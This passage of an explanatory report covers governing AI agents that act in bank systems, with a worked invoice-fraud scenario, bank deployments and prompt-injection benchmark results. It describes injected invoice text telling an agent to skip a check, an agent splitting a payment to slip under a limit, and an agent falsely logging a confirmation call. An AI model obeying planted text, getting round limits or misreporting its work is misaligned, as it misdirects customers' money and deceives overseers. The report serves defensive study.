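# Governing AI agents that take actions in banking systems

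## How an AI agent acts inside a bank, and which controls it meets

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls software tools in a loop until it has finished a task. Banks have begun to use agents to look up accounts, change customer records and start payments. Until recently, clerks did this work, as did conventional programs in which a programmer had written out every step. Governing agents means deciding what they may do alone and who is responsible when money goes to the wrong place. Banks already have controls for both, but designed them for people and conventional software, and agents don't fit well into either category.

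### From text to action

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the model samples from probabilities, the same prompt can yield different answers, as Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund. Operators can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, and in finance they typically keep it very low. Even then, Davidovic and Tourpe add, nobody can guarantee that the model will reproduce its result for an individual transaction. Models also sometimes generate plausible but false statements.

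A model on its own produces only text, and somebody has to act on that text before anything happens. An agent acts without that step because the bank's programmers connect the model to software that offers it a list of tools. Each tool is a function in another system, such as looking up an account, updating an address or sending a payment. PromptLayer's *How to build an Anthropic agent loop*, a guide for developers, describes the cycle. The software sends the model a task, standing instructions and the list of tools. The model reads these, plans, and returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and supplies its inputs. The software checks the request, runs it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or a limit in the software stops it.

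An AI model can reach a bank's systems only through tool calls. One such call might read "send payment, to account ending 7734, amount 48,000 pounds". In a chat window that text moves no money, but once the bank's software passes it to the payment system, it is a payment order. The tool call is therefore where text becomes action and where the bank can refuse it.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use it assume everyone else shares their definition. He praises the distinction that two engineers at the AI developer Anthropic drew between workflows, which follow steps that programmers fixed beforehand, and agents, in which the model directs its own steps and use of tools. The distinction matters to a bank because it can test a fixed sequence from end to end, but an agent may reach the same result by a route that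 nobody tried.

The controls also depend on whether the agent belongs to the bank or to a customer. Large banks already run agents in their own systems, and a bank chooses the tools and limits of the agents it deploys. A customer's agent acts on the customer's account or card, as when a shopping assistant pays at the checkout. The bank sees only the requests that this agent sends, and must work out whether the customer authorised them. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reported that two industry leaders think banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. Banks' and customers' agents may soon deal with each other directly. According to GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services*, Kenneth Gay of the Monetary Authority of Singapore said that financial institutions' clients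 now ask where the institutions' agents are, so that their own agents can talk to them.

### A £48,000 invoice

Suppose a building firm has an account at a UK bank. The bank's service desk receives an email in the firm's name, saying that the firm's timber supplier has a new account. The sender asks the bank to change the account number it holds for the supplier and pay the attached invoice for £48,000 that day. The bank's AI agent receives the request. It has tools for the customer database, the list of saved payees and the payment system.

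| Step | What the agent does | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the email and the invoice | Reading |
| 2 | Finds the firm's customer record and compares the sender's address with the one on file | Reading |
| 3 | Finds the supplier among the firm's saved payees, with the old account number | Reading |
| 4 | Asks the receiving bank whether the name on the new account matches the supplier's | Reading |
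| 5 | Checks the firm's balance and payment limits | Reading |
| 6 | Replaces the old account number with the new one | Changing a record |
| 7 | Creates a payment order for £48,000 and puts it in a queue | Changing a record |
| 8 | Releases the order | Moving money |
| 9 | Writes up the case file and emails a confirmation to the firm | Changing a record |

Every step from 6 onwards is a consequential action, meaning it moves money, changes a record others rely on, or binds a customer. The reading steps change nothing, but an agent that reads too widely can expose confidential data. All the later steps also depend on what the agent read.

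The email may be a forgery sent by a fraudster who has broken into the firm's mailbox. It would then come from the correct address and pass the comparison in step 2. A careful clerk would call the firm on the number already on file, not the one in the email. The agent will arrange such a call only if the bank has given it a way to do so and requires the call before the agent can proceed.

The invoice may carry a second kind of attack, prompt injection, in which an agent treats text hidden in material it reads as an instruction. White text on a white page might state that the client has already confirmed the new details and that the name check is unnecessary. A clerk would not see this text, but the model receives it in the same stream as its genuine instructions and may act on it.

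Payments can also go wrong when no criminal is involved. The agent may confuse two suppliers with similar names, or treat the receiving bank's answer of "close match" in step 4 as a "match". If the payment system is slow to respond in step 8, the agent may call the tool again and pay the invoice twice. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, describes a more awkward case, in which an agent takes an unexpected step to achieve its assigned goal and so creates a weakness that staff may struggle to spot in real time. For example, if the firm limited any single payment to £25,000, an agent instructed to settle requests the same day might get around the limit by splitting the invoice into two payments of £24,000.

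Step 6 should get more scrutiny than it tends to. It moves no money, but every later payment to the supplier will go to the new account number, including payments by the firm's own staff who never saw the email. A rule that permits payments only to saved payees will also let step 8 through, because the fraudster's account is by then a saved payee. At step 9, if the agent writes in the case file that the firm confirmed the change by telephone when no such call took place, an investigator who relies on the file will find nothing wrong.

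### The controls that already exist

Under the maker-checker rule, one party prepares a transaction and a different party approves it. Here the agent could prepare and queue the order, leaving an employee to release it. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed similar arrangements in a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They include human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value, and restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems. A second approver helps only if the screen shows the right facts. An employee who sees the supplier's name and the amount, but not that the account number changed four minutes ago, has little reason to object. The FSB also advised firms to investigate cases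 where staff approve whatever an agent recommends.

An entitlement is a specific right to see or do something in a bank system, granted to a named identity. Employees have personal logins, while software has a service identity, a login that belongs to no person. The bank could let the agent view the payee list but not edit it. The FSB recommended individual identifiers for agents and the principle of "least privilege", under which an agent holds only the permissions its task needs. Entitlements work regardless of what the model generates. If the agent's service identity has no right to release payments, the payment system rejects the tool call, even when a forged invoice has led the agent to attempt the payment.

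Segregation of duties means that no single identity should hold rights that together would let it complete and hide a wrong transaction. A clerk who edits payee details cannot also release payments, and neither that clerk nor the person who releases them can rewrite the log. An agent that carries out all nine steps under one login breaks this rule. Banks have a commercial reason to build such an agent, since much of the saving comes from handling a request from start to finish. They could divide the steps among several agents with separate logins, but two agents that run on the same model and read the same forged invoice may well make the same mistake.

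The three lines of defence divide responsibility among groups of staff. The first line is the business unit that does the work and owns its risks, here the payments team that runs the agent. The second line is the risk managers and compliance officers, who set limits and challenge the payments team's decisions. The third line is internal audit, which independently examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. If the £48,000 is misdirected, the payments team has to repair the process, the risk managers have to explain why they accepted the agent's limits, and the auditors will check whether anyone tested those limits.

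Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Banks developed model risk management for calculations such as credit scores. They keep an inventory of their models, monitor how each performs, and require validation, which is independent testing of whether a model is fit for its stated use. A validator can compare a credit score with what the borrower later did. An agent produces a chain of actions instead of a score, and the FSB pointed out that an assessor has to judge whether those actions were appropriate as well as whether the agent reached its goal. It called the assessment of agents an active area of research. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, which adds to the work because handling the invoice correctly once is little evidence that an agent will do so the next hundred times. Authorities disagree on whether model risk management should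 include agents, and US model risk guidance does not cover them.

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The staff who manage it map how work flows through the bank, record incidents and plan for breakdowns. Their responsibilities include duplicate payments and the backlog of requests that builds up when the language model's supplier has an outage. The FSB gave the example of an agent that misunderstands unclear instructions and carries out an automated task wrongly.

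Conduct rules cover whether a bank gives its customers clear information, treats them fairly and offers them a way to complain and obtain redress. The building firm is owed fair treatment whether a clerk or a program opened the email. However, the FSB warned that automated dealings with customers may make it unclear who is responsible, and that customers who do not know what part AI played may be unable to challenge a decision.

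### Why an agent meets all of them at once

All the controls apply to a single request when the agent handles the invoice, because the agent has a login, produces variable output, depends on several other systems, and has a customer waiting. A clerk needs entitlements and a checker, but not validation. A fraud-scoring model needs validation, but it has no login with which to send money. The program that pays salaries every month does have such a login, but it follows the same steps each time.

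In most banks, different departments run these controls, so each can do its job properly and still miss the danger. Validators may establish that the agent reads 99 invoices in 100 correctly, and the team that manages logins may grant exactly the rights that the payments team requested. Unless someone considers the error rate and the access rights together, nobody will have asked what the agent could do with those rights when it misreads an invoice.

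The FSB's final guidance in October asks firms to recognise that an agent's reasoning differs from a person's, and that it may pursue its goal in a way nobody expected. The June draft had suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents as "synthetic employees", but the FSB removed the idea, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported. The change seems right, because controls on staff rely heavily on things that no one writes down. A clerk who finds the timber supplier's request odd will mention it to a colleague, and knows that a bad enough mistake could end their career. A bank cannot count on either in an agent, so it has to build pauses and checks into the process.

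### Payments that cannot come back

A recallable payment is one that the sending bank can still cancel or reverse on its own authority. The order waiting in the queue after step 7 is recallable because an employee can delete it. The law treats a final payment as complete, so the sending bank can ask for the money back but cannot take it. Davidovic and Tourpe count instant payment networks among the systems that execute instructions with irrevocable legal finality, along with real-time gross settlement systems, which settle payments between banks one at a time. A same-day UK payment of £48,000 would normally go through such a system, and a fraudster can empty the receiving account within minutes.

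An action that cannot be reversed needs a control before it happens. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action beforehand; with a human on the loop, a person watches and can step in. Watching may be enough for a mistaken address, which somebody can correct the next day, but not for the release of a final payment, which the watcher would notice too late to stop. Yet a bank can hardly have a person approve every step. The FSB noted in its draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, and that real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as the use of agents grows. In its final guidance, according to The Express Tribune, the FSB calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. For the building firm's request, sensible triggers would include any change to a payee's account number and any large payment to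 an account whose details changed in the past few days.

Davidovic and Tourpe propose a three-layer design that keeps the model's variability out of the authorisation and execution of payments. In the first layer, the agent interprets the request and drafts a payment order. In the second, conventional code with fixed rules decides whether the order may proceed, so the same order under the same conditions always gets the same decision. In the third, the settlement system executes authorised orders without altering them. Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a design principle and do not claim that all existing systems work this way.

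The separation would stop the agent from paying an invoice above the firm's limit or releasing an order that lacks a second approval. It would offer less protection against the forged email. Fixed rules can check an order only against the bank's records, and if the agent has already changed the supplier's account number, the fraudulent order will match those records. Davidovic and Tourpe observe that most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an authorised instruction from the account holder or its legally recognised agent. The forged email has no such instruction behind it, and the bank's surest way to find that out is to ring the building firm before step 6.

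## What large banks have let agents do since 2024

BNY, a large New York bank, lets an AI agent alter the details of payments that are about to go out, which is close to the riskiest part of the £48,000 example. An employee reviews each payment after the agent has altered it. Other large banks describe agents that stay further from the money. A scale with five steps makes the deployments easier to compare:

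1. Reads: the agent looks things up and analyses them.
2. Drafts: it writes a reply, a recommendation or some code, which has no effect until a person adopts it.
3. Changes records: it writes to a record that others rely on.
4. Prepares payments: it creates or alters a payment order, and a person decides whether to release it.
5. Pays without case-by-case approval.

The scale ranks authority, which is only a rough guide to possible harm. Changing a supplier's account number, as in the invoice example, is step 3, but it can do more damage than correcting a postcode on a single payment, which is step 4.

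### BNY's "digital employees"

BNY calls its agents "digital employees" and gives them their own logins and human managers. *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (Bousquette, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, described the first two designs. One repaired security flaws in the bank's code and the other validated payment instructions. Each ran as a few dozen copies, and BNY confined each copy to a single team so that none had access to information from across the company. The coding agent could log in, find a flaw and write a patch, but a human manager had to approve the patch, which puts the agent at step 2.

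The payments agent goes further. Microsoft's May 2026 case study, *The making of a frontier firm*, reports that BNY's staff used to repair thousands of payments a day by hand because of malformed addresses or missing country codes. The bank had tried scripts that clicked through its screens in a fixed order, but maintaining them took so much effort that staff were in effect doing two jobs, said Rachel Lewis, who leads the use of AI in BNY's operations. In spring 2025, her team and the bank's engineers built an agent with a narrow task. It reads the supplier's address on a cross-border payment and queries a mapping service to find out whether, for example, "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to an employee for review, which is step 4.

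Another BNY agent handles clients' questions about payments. If a client emails to ask why a transfer has not settled, the agent judges how urgent the message is, collects records from several systems and drafts an answer. A manager reviews the draft before it goes out.

BNY's results look good, though they mostly measure speed. Microsoft reports that payment validations that once took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) listed the second figure among its highlights in October. Fewer open investigations might mean that fewer payments go wrong, or only that staff close cases faster, and Microsoft does not separate the two. Microsoft also sells BNY cloud computing and office software, so it has an interest in how these results are read.

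In Microsoft's account, reviewers were sending back some of the payments agent's work. The team concluded that the work was not wrong and that the reviewers were following old habits, so it responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining". This may have been sensible, but a reviewer who rejects good work out of habit is at least looking at it. If a bank trains that habit away, its reviewers could start approving work automatically, which the FSB has advised firms to investigate.

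The number of digital employees is a poor measure of how much BNY has delegated. BNY had over 100 in October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported that it had 134 by February 2026, alongside about 48,100 human staff, and Microsoft put the number at nearly 140 in May. But in 2025 the bank's "dozens" of digital employees were copies of two designs, while Microsoft describes each one as a "super agent" assembled from several agents, so the 2025 figure and Microsoft's may not measure the same thing.

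The BNY agents that Microsoft and Bousquette describe are autonomous in that they work through a task without a person prompting each move, but a person still decides whether the result takes effect. Chief executive Robin Vince's letter to shareholders in BNY's *Annual Report 2025* says the 134 systems "operate autonomously alongside human colleagues", and a reader with only that sentence could reasonably place them at step 5.

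### Goldman Sachs and the exceptions

Goldman Sachs, a US investment bank, has chosen work that requires more judgement. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* reported that the bank planned to use Claude, Anthropic's model, in two back-office jobs. Trade accounting compares the bank's own records of trades with those of the other parties and their banks. Client onboarding includes "know your customer" checks, in which a bank establishes who a new client is and who owns the client's business.

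Both jobs follow rules, but Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, said they need a language model because the rules leave exceptions, such as an identity document that is about to expire. If a bank processes 100 million transactions a day and 1% do not fit the rules, staff have a million cases to sort out each day. The rules-based system still handles the ordinary cases, and the agent handles the exceptions. This division makes commercial sense, but it gives the agent the cases for which nobody has written down the right answer.

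Goldman's agents review documents, extract names and facts, and decide whether the client must send another document. They may also decide that a client's spouse needs a separate check as co-owner of a company. Argenti called these "micro decisions within boundaries". Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that Goldman keeps a human in the loop and that Claude is not the system of record, meaning that the accounting and compliance systems still hold the authoritative data. His description would place the agents at step 2. But he does not work for Goldman, and the bank has not explained what its reviewers see or which decisions reach them.

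That omission matters in onboarding. A reviewer can check an address that BNY's agent has corrected, but an onboarding agent that wrongly decides the spouse needs no check produces no file to review. The reviewer won't see the mistake unless the bank also samples cases in which the agent did nothing. Trade accounting is easier to supervise because, as Bandyopadhyay pointed out, a conventional program can compare a settlement amount extracted by Claude with the ledger entry.

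Critics worry that fraudsters will find agents easier to fool than people, who sometimes sense that something is wrong. Argenti disagreed, saying that tricking people is already the most effective way into a company and that people get tired after lunch. He is right about phishing, but his argument doesn't cover prompt injection, which has no effect on a clerk. Copies of an agent are also more alike than clerks are, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

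Argenti's colleague Chris Churchman, who runs Marquee, Goldman's digital platform for institutional clients, has been more cautious about what models can do. He discussed Marquee's new AI system in a podcast that the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 summarised in *高盛的“AI实战”*. The system breaks a question into parts, searches the bank's research and trading-desk commentary, and writes and runs calculations where needed. Only Goldman staff can use it. The system is at step 1, but Churchman described a problem that applies to the whole scale. An answer in which 90% of the facts are right may have no practical value, because the user does not know which 10% are wrong and has to check everything. Goldman is therefore aiming for a system in which staff can trace every important statement to a document or a repeatable calculation.

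Goldman has also withdrawn some tools from its traders and bankers. Its developers have used coding agents for about two years, with people writing the specifications and reviewing the code. Traders and bankers later gained access too and used the tools for work such as monitoring clients' trading flows. Cornelißen (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in *Goldman Sachs*, writes that an internal policy updated in October 2026 restricted the advanced tools to engineers and the quantitative specialists known as "strats". Cornelißen finds the bank's reasons weak and thinks the problem lies in rules and training. The change came only months after Argenti had praised non-technical staff for building their own software.

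BNY lets everyone build agents, as PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reported, and nearly half of its employees are doing so, according to the bank's annual report. But Microsoft describes a governance chart at BNY with sixteen steps between an idea and a working agent, including review boards and model risk evaluations.

### JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and BMO

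Derek Waldron, chief analytics officer of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told Bousquette in 2025 that how much access to give an agent was an open question the bank would have to settle case by case. He said agents differ from both employees and traditional software, so they may need their own kind of system connections and access management. At the time, 230,000 employees could use the bank's general chatbot, and JPMorgan planned to develop more autonomous versions for particular jobs.

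Barclays, a UK bank, runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). The article also repeated Anthropic's statement that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use its model, which could mean anything from a chatbot for staff to an agent with a login. It appeared in the week that Anthropic sold shares to the public, when the company had a strong reason to advertise its customers. The email figure is more informative because it can be used to estimate how much staff time human approval would take. Spending one minute checking the model's work on each message would take 2,000 hours a day, or about 250 people working full time. A bank handling that many emails probably approves some categories of output in advance and checks samples of the rest, but the figure doesn't show whether Barclays does this.

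BMO, a Canadian bank, may have moved closest to retail customers. Its executives promoted "agentic card servicing" when they presented results in December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026). That label is too broad to place the system on the scale. Card servicing can mean explaining a charge, which only involves reading records, or changing the address where the bank sends new cards, which alters a record and is a well-known route for fraud.

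| Bank and agent | What it does | Highest step shown | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNY, payment repair | Corrects addresses and country codes | 4, prepares payments | An employee reviews the corrected payment |
| BNY, client enquiries | Gathers records and writes replies | 2, drafts | A manager reviews the reply |
| BNY, code repair | Finds flaws and writes patches | 2, drafts | A manager approves the patch |
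| Goldman Sachs, onboarding and trade accounting | Extracts facts and decides whether more documents are necessary | 2, drafts (an outside analyst's description) | A person in the loop, role unclear |
| Goldman Sachs, Marquee's AI system | Searches research and runs calculations | 1, reads | Staff judge the answer themselves |
| Barclays, client emails | Processes 120,000 messages a day | At least 1, reads | Unclear |
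| BMO, card servicing | Serves cardholders | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these agents has been shown to make payments without approval. It is more surprising that none has been shown to reach the third step, changing records, because much back-office work ends that way. For example, a new client needs a client file, and a cardholder who moves house needs a new address on the system. Either employees still make all those changes after an agent has done the preparation, or some agents make the changes, which attract less scrutiny than payments, and the banks have not drawn attention to it.

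### The adoption figures

Reports that 51% of banks were piloting AI agents began to circulate in July 2026, including PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), which drew on Reuters. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reported similarly that more than half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage. Surveys of the whole financial sector may overstate adoption by banks. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), young financial technology companies led established institutions by 47% to 30% in the adoption of advanced AI.

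*Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the trade association techUK, explicitly describes the UK deployments it documents as production systems rather than pilots. That may well be true of the cases it chose, but technology suppliers make up much of techUK's membership, and a collection of successful cases cannot establish how common such deployments are.

The best official evidence comes from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, which survey the firms they supervise. They published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to a Financial Times report on the results, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to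 execute trades in the coming year. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI make trading decisions, according to the same article.

The 80% and 51% figures conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys covered different firms and a firm can count as a deployer if it has just one agent that summarises meetings. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that 86% of UK firms use some kind of AI. If the 86% and the 80% are shares of the same group of firms, almost every firm that uses AI claims to have an agent, which suggests that many respondents applied the word loosely.

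The 2% figure also calls for caution. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so it may represent two firms. Those firms may not be banks, since the FCA also supervises insurers and investment managers, and their highly autonomous agents may not handle payments. The firms also rated themselves, and readers can't match their answers to the deployments described above. The previous edition, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), anonymised the answers and grouped them by sector. The 2% is still the most useful of these figures, because it comes from the only one of these surveys known to cover how much freedom the agents have.

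### How good is the approval?

The named deployments and the official survey both show that banks have put agents into a lot of work and, where the details are public, have kept a person at the point where the work takes effect. The agent that comes closest to moving money also has the narrowest task, and a reviewer can look up the right answer. Microsoft reports that BNY deliberately kept the agent's scope narrow so that it would be trustworthy and auditable at a bank where one misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer.

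How useful the approval is depends on the time and information the reviewer has. Argenti expects the same group of people to handle five to ten times as many cases with agents. If a person still decides every case, each case gets between a tenth and a fifth of the staff time it used to. Some of the saved time went to typing and searching, which is no loss, but some of it gave clerks the chance to notice that an invoice looked strange. It is unclear whether BNY's 30 seconds for a payment validation include the employee's review. If they do, the employee has at most 30 seconds to check an address.

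Banks may not fully understand the systems they are approving either. According to 凤凰网's account of the 2026 UK survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed to understand these outside systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances.

Microsoft's case study, BNY's annual report and American Banker's article on Goldman describe no damaging mistakes by agents and give no error rates. This is weak evidence of safety, because a bank that catches an agent's error before the payment goes out has no reason to announce it, and suppliers do not write case studies about failures.

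Public statements also leave open what would happen if an agent tried to skip the reviewer. The payment system might reject the attempt because the agent's login has no right to release money, or the only barrier might be an instruction telling the agent to wait. Both arrangements fit the phrase "human in the loop", and an outsider would need to see the agent's entitlements to tell them apart. Banks could more easily disclose the quality of the work. BNY's managers already watch a dashboard that records missed transactions and the outcomes of approvals, so the bank presumably knows how often its reviewers reject a corrected payment and could publish the figure.

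## Permissions for agents, tested in a simulated bank

Banks rarely publish what their agents' logins allow, so most of the evidence on agents' permissions comes from simulations. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), built at the Swiss university ETH Zurich and the security company Invariant Labs, has become the standard one. It simulates four workplaces, including a bank. Some of the material an agent reads contains planted instructions, and the test measures how often the agent carries them out.

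### How the simulated bank works

An agent in the simulated bank has 11 tools for reading transactions and files, sending money and changing account details. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 16 ordinary tasks for it, such as paying a bill the user has saved as a text file. They also wrote nine goals for an attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases. The four workplaces together have 97 tasks and 629 test cases.

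In each case, the environment plants the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read during its task, such as a bill. When the agent stops, conventional code compares the accounts before and after to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because planted text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

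The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest. Models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and the main attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in nearly half of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weak models often failed at the attacker's task too.

The simulated agent works for an account holder, so it resembles a customer's agent more than one in a bank's back office. The danger is similar for both, because each reads documents from strangers and can send money.

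### Newer models and newer attacks

Some models from 2026 resist the original attacks almost completely. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) ran 20 banking cases each on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and no attack succeeded against either model, even without added defences. *The Same Zero* (2026) covered the full banking suite with four types of attack, 576 runs in all, and found that 4.3% of attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-chat. But a bank that runs an older model may still see results like those of 2024. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on all four workplaces, and attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases.

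A score of zero also doesn't rule out problems. Claude Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks while under attack, so planted text could still stop the work. In the runs with Kodathala's added permission check, the two models attempted a total of seven actions that served the attacker, including payments and password changes, and the check blocked them all.

The original attacks have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to prepare for them. A real attacker would keep adjusting the text until something worked. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates this by having a language model rewrite each attack. The original attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro in fewer than 10% of cases. The rewritten ones succeeded in 13.2% of cases on the banking suite, even with a program screening what the agent read for planted instructions.

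People can also write prompt injections that work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which participants attacked agents across 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that participants made 272,000 attacks and that some succeeded against each of the 13 leading models, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

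A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection because an attacker can send many invoices. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, attempts on the same system are related. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model since replaced by newer ones. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 99% within 25. The environment also made a large difference, as the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

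A fraudster may not need to plant instructions. In *FraudBench* (2026), simulated fraudsters tried to persuade banking agents to break the bank's policies. The best of four models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, resisted in 64.5% of 107 tasks, and the weakest in 49.5%. These results are preliminary, from a single attempt at each task, but they suggest that the forged email about the £48,000 invoice could succeed without any hidden text.

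Permissions are therefore the first control to get right. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it stays within its own rights but uses them for someone who should not have them. Better models make this happen less often, while permissions limit the consequences when it does. In another of Kodathala's tests, someone without authority asked 15 models to take forbidden actions. Individual models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. When a separate permission check controlled the models' access to their tools, no attack succeeded.

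### Whose authority the agent carries

The bank starts by giving every agent its own service identity. If ten agents share a login, the payment system cannot set different limits for each of them, and the bank cannot shut off one without stopping the other nine. BNY already gives its agents separate logins. Banks can create these identities with SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running software so that other systems can verify which program is calling.

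A service identity shows which agent is acting, but not for whom. The second step is therefore a delegated token, a signed digital pass that the agent presents with each tool call. It identifies both the agent and the person who gave it the work. Kodathala notes that OAuth, a widely used standard for letting a program act on someone's behalf, has an extension called token exchange that can put both identities in one token. The payment system can then trace a request to, say, invoice agent 12, working for a particular clerk on a particular case.

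Third, the token permits only actions that both the agent and the person it works for may take. Suppose a clerk may view records, change payees and prepare payments of up to £50,000, while the agent may view records and prepare payments of up to £10,000. When the agent works for that clerk, it can view records and prepare payments of up to £10,000, but it cannot change payees. The rule also prevents a junior employee from using an agent to take actions the employee may not take.

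If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the new token should carry only the permissions that all three share. Otherwise, a restricted agent could get around its limits by asking a less restricted one for help.

The building firm's email is harder to handle because a fraudster may have sent it. The token should therefore name the clerk who opened the case, and the firm's authority should count only after the firm has confirmed the request through a channel the bank trusts. Kodathala's design follows similar logic. It places a gateway, a checkpoint for tool calls, on a separate computer that the agent cannot alter. Users sign their messages with a secret key, and the gateway ties each tool call to the latest signed message, so a claim in an invoice that a director approved the payment confers no rights.

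Fourth, tokens expire. A token might last ten minutes and cover one case, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it. Expiry also helps against an attack that Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated, in which an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to wait until a later task gives it the tools the attacker needs. The bank must also clear the agent's working memory between cases, or the instruction will still be there when the agent gets its next token.

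The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on applying such standards to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on identifying agents, delegating authority to them and linking their actions to people. The paper also covers logging, which depends on these identities. They ask how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, but do not answer this. The paper excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it does not yet cover customers' agents. Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session on NIST's next steps, that the draft drew over 600 formal responses. For now, banks have to assemble their own arrangements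 from standards that mostly predate AI agents.

### Limits on payee, amount and frequency

Identity checks do little against an instruction hidden in an invoice, because the agent acts on it with the clerk's genuine authority. Kodathala acknowledges that a list of known payees did the blocking in the AgentDojo results, and that any system with the same list would have blocked the same calls. Agents therefore need limits on their actions, such as whom they may pay, how much and how often.

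The limits have to apply to every way an agent can move money. When Kodathala left two agent systems' built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools and never used the gateway. A bank could make the same mistake by putting strict limits on an agent's payment tool and then giving the agent a web browser already logged in to the payment system.

With limits in place, a bank can calculate the most an agent could pay out wrongly before anyone notices:

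largest loss = amount per payment × payments per hour × hours until detection

Suppose an agent may make up to six payments an hour of up to £10,000 each, and staff compare its payments with the underlying requests every four hours. The largest loss between checks is £10,000 × 6 × 4 = £240,000. This assumes that every payment is wrong, is as large as the limit allows and cannot be recovered. The figure does not depend on the quality of the model, so it holds even if an attacker controls the agent completely.

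Detection time deserves as much attention as the payment limit. Galletti warned that the problems an agent causes can compound while it keeps working in a bank's systems. If staff checked every hour, the largest loss would fall to £60,000. If the problem began at five on a Friday afternoon and nobody checked until nine on Monday morning, the largest loss would reach £3.84 million over 64 hours. A total limit of £60,000 a day would stop the payments after the first hour.

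The bank also has to count payments across all copies of an agent. If 20 copies each have their own counter, the £240,000 becomes £4.8 million. Kodathala similarly says that gateways running on several machines must share their counters.

An agent could split the £48,000 invoice into payments under the £10,000 limit, so the bank also needs a daily limit on how much any one payee can receive, with a lower limit for payees whose details have recently changed.

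The formula also leaves out the damage from changed records. An agent that can alter six suppliers' account numbers an hour could alter 24 in four hours. If the firms' own staff then paid each supplier £15,000, they would send £360,000 to the wrong accounts. None of that would count towards the agent's payment limits, because the agent would not have made the payments.

### Dividing up the £48,000 request

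Segregation of duties deals with this by giving payee changes and payments to different identities. For the building firm's request, the bank could divide the work as follows:

| Identity | What it reads | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Email, invoice, customer record | Open a case and propose a payee change | Change payees, prepare or release payments |
| Payee clerk | Proposed change, telephone number on file | Ring the firm and change the payee | Prepare or release payments |
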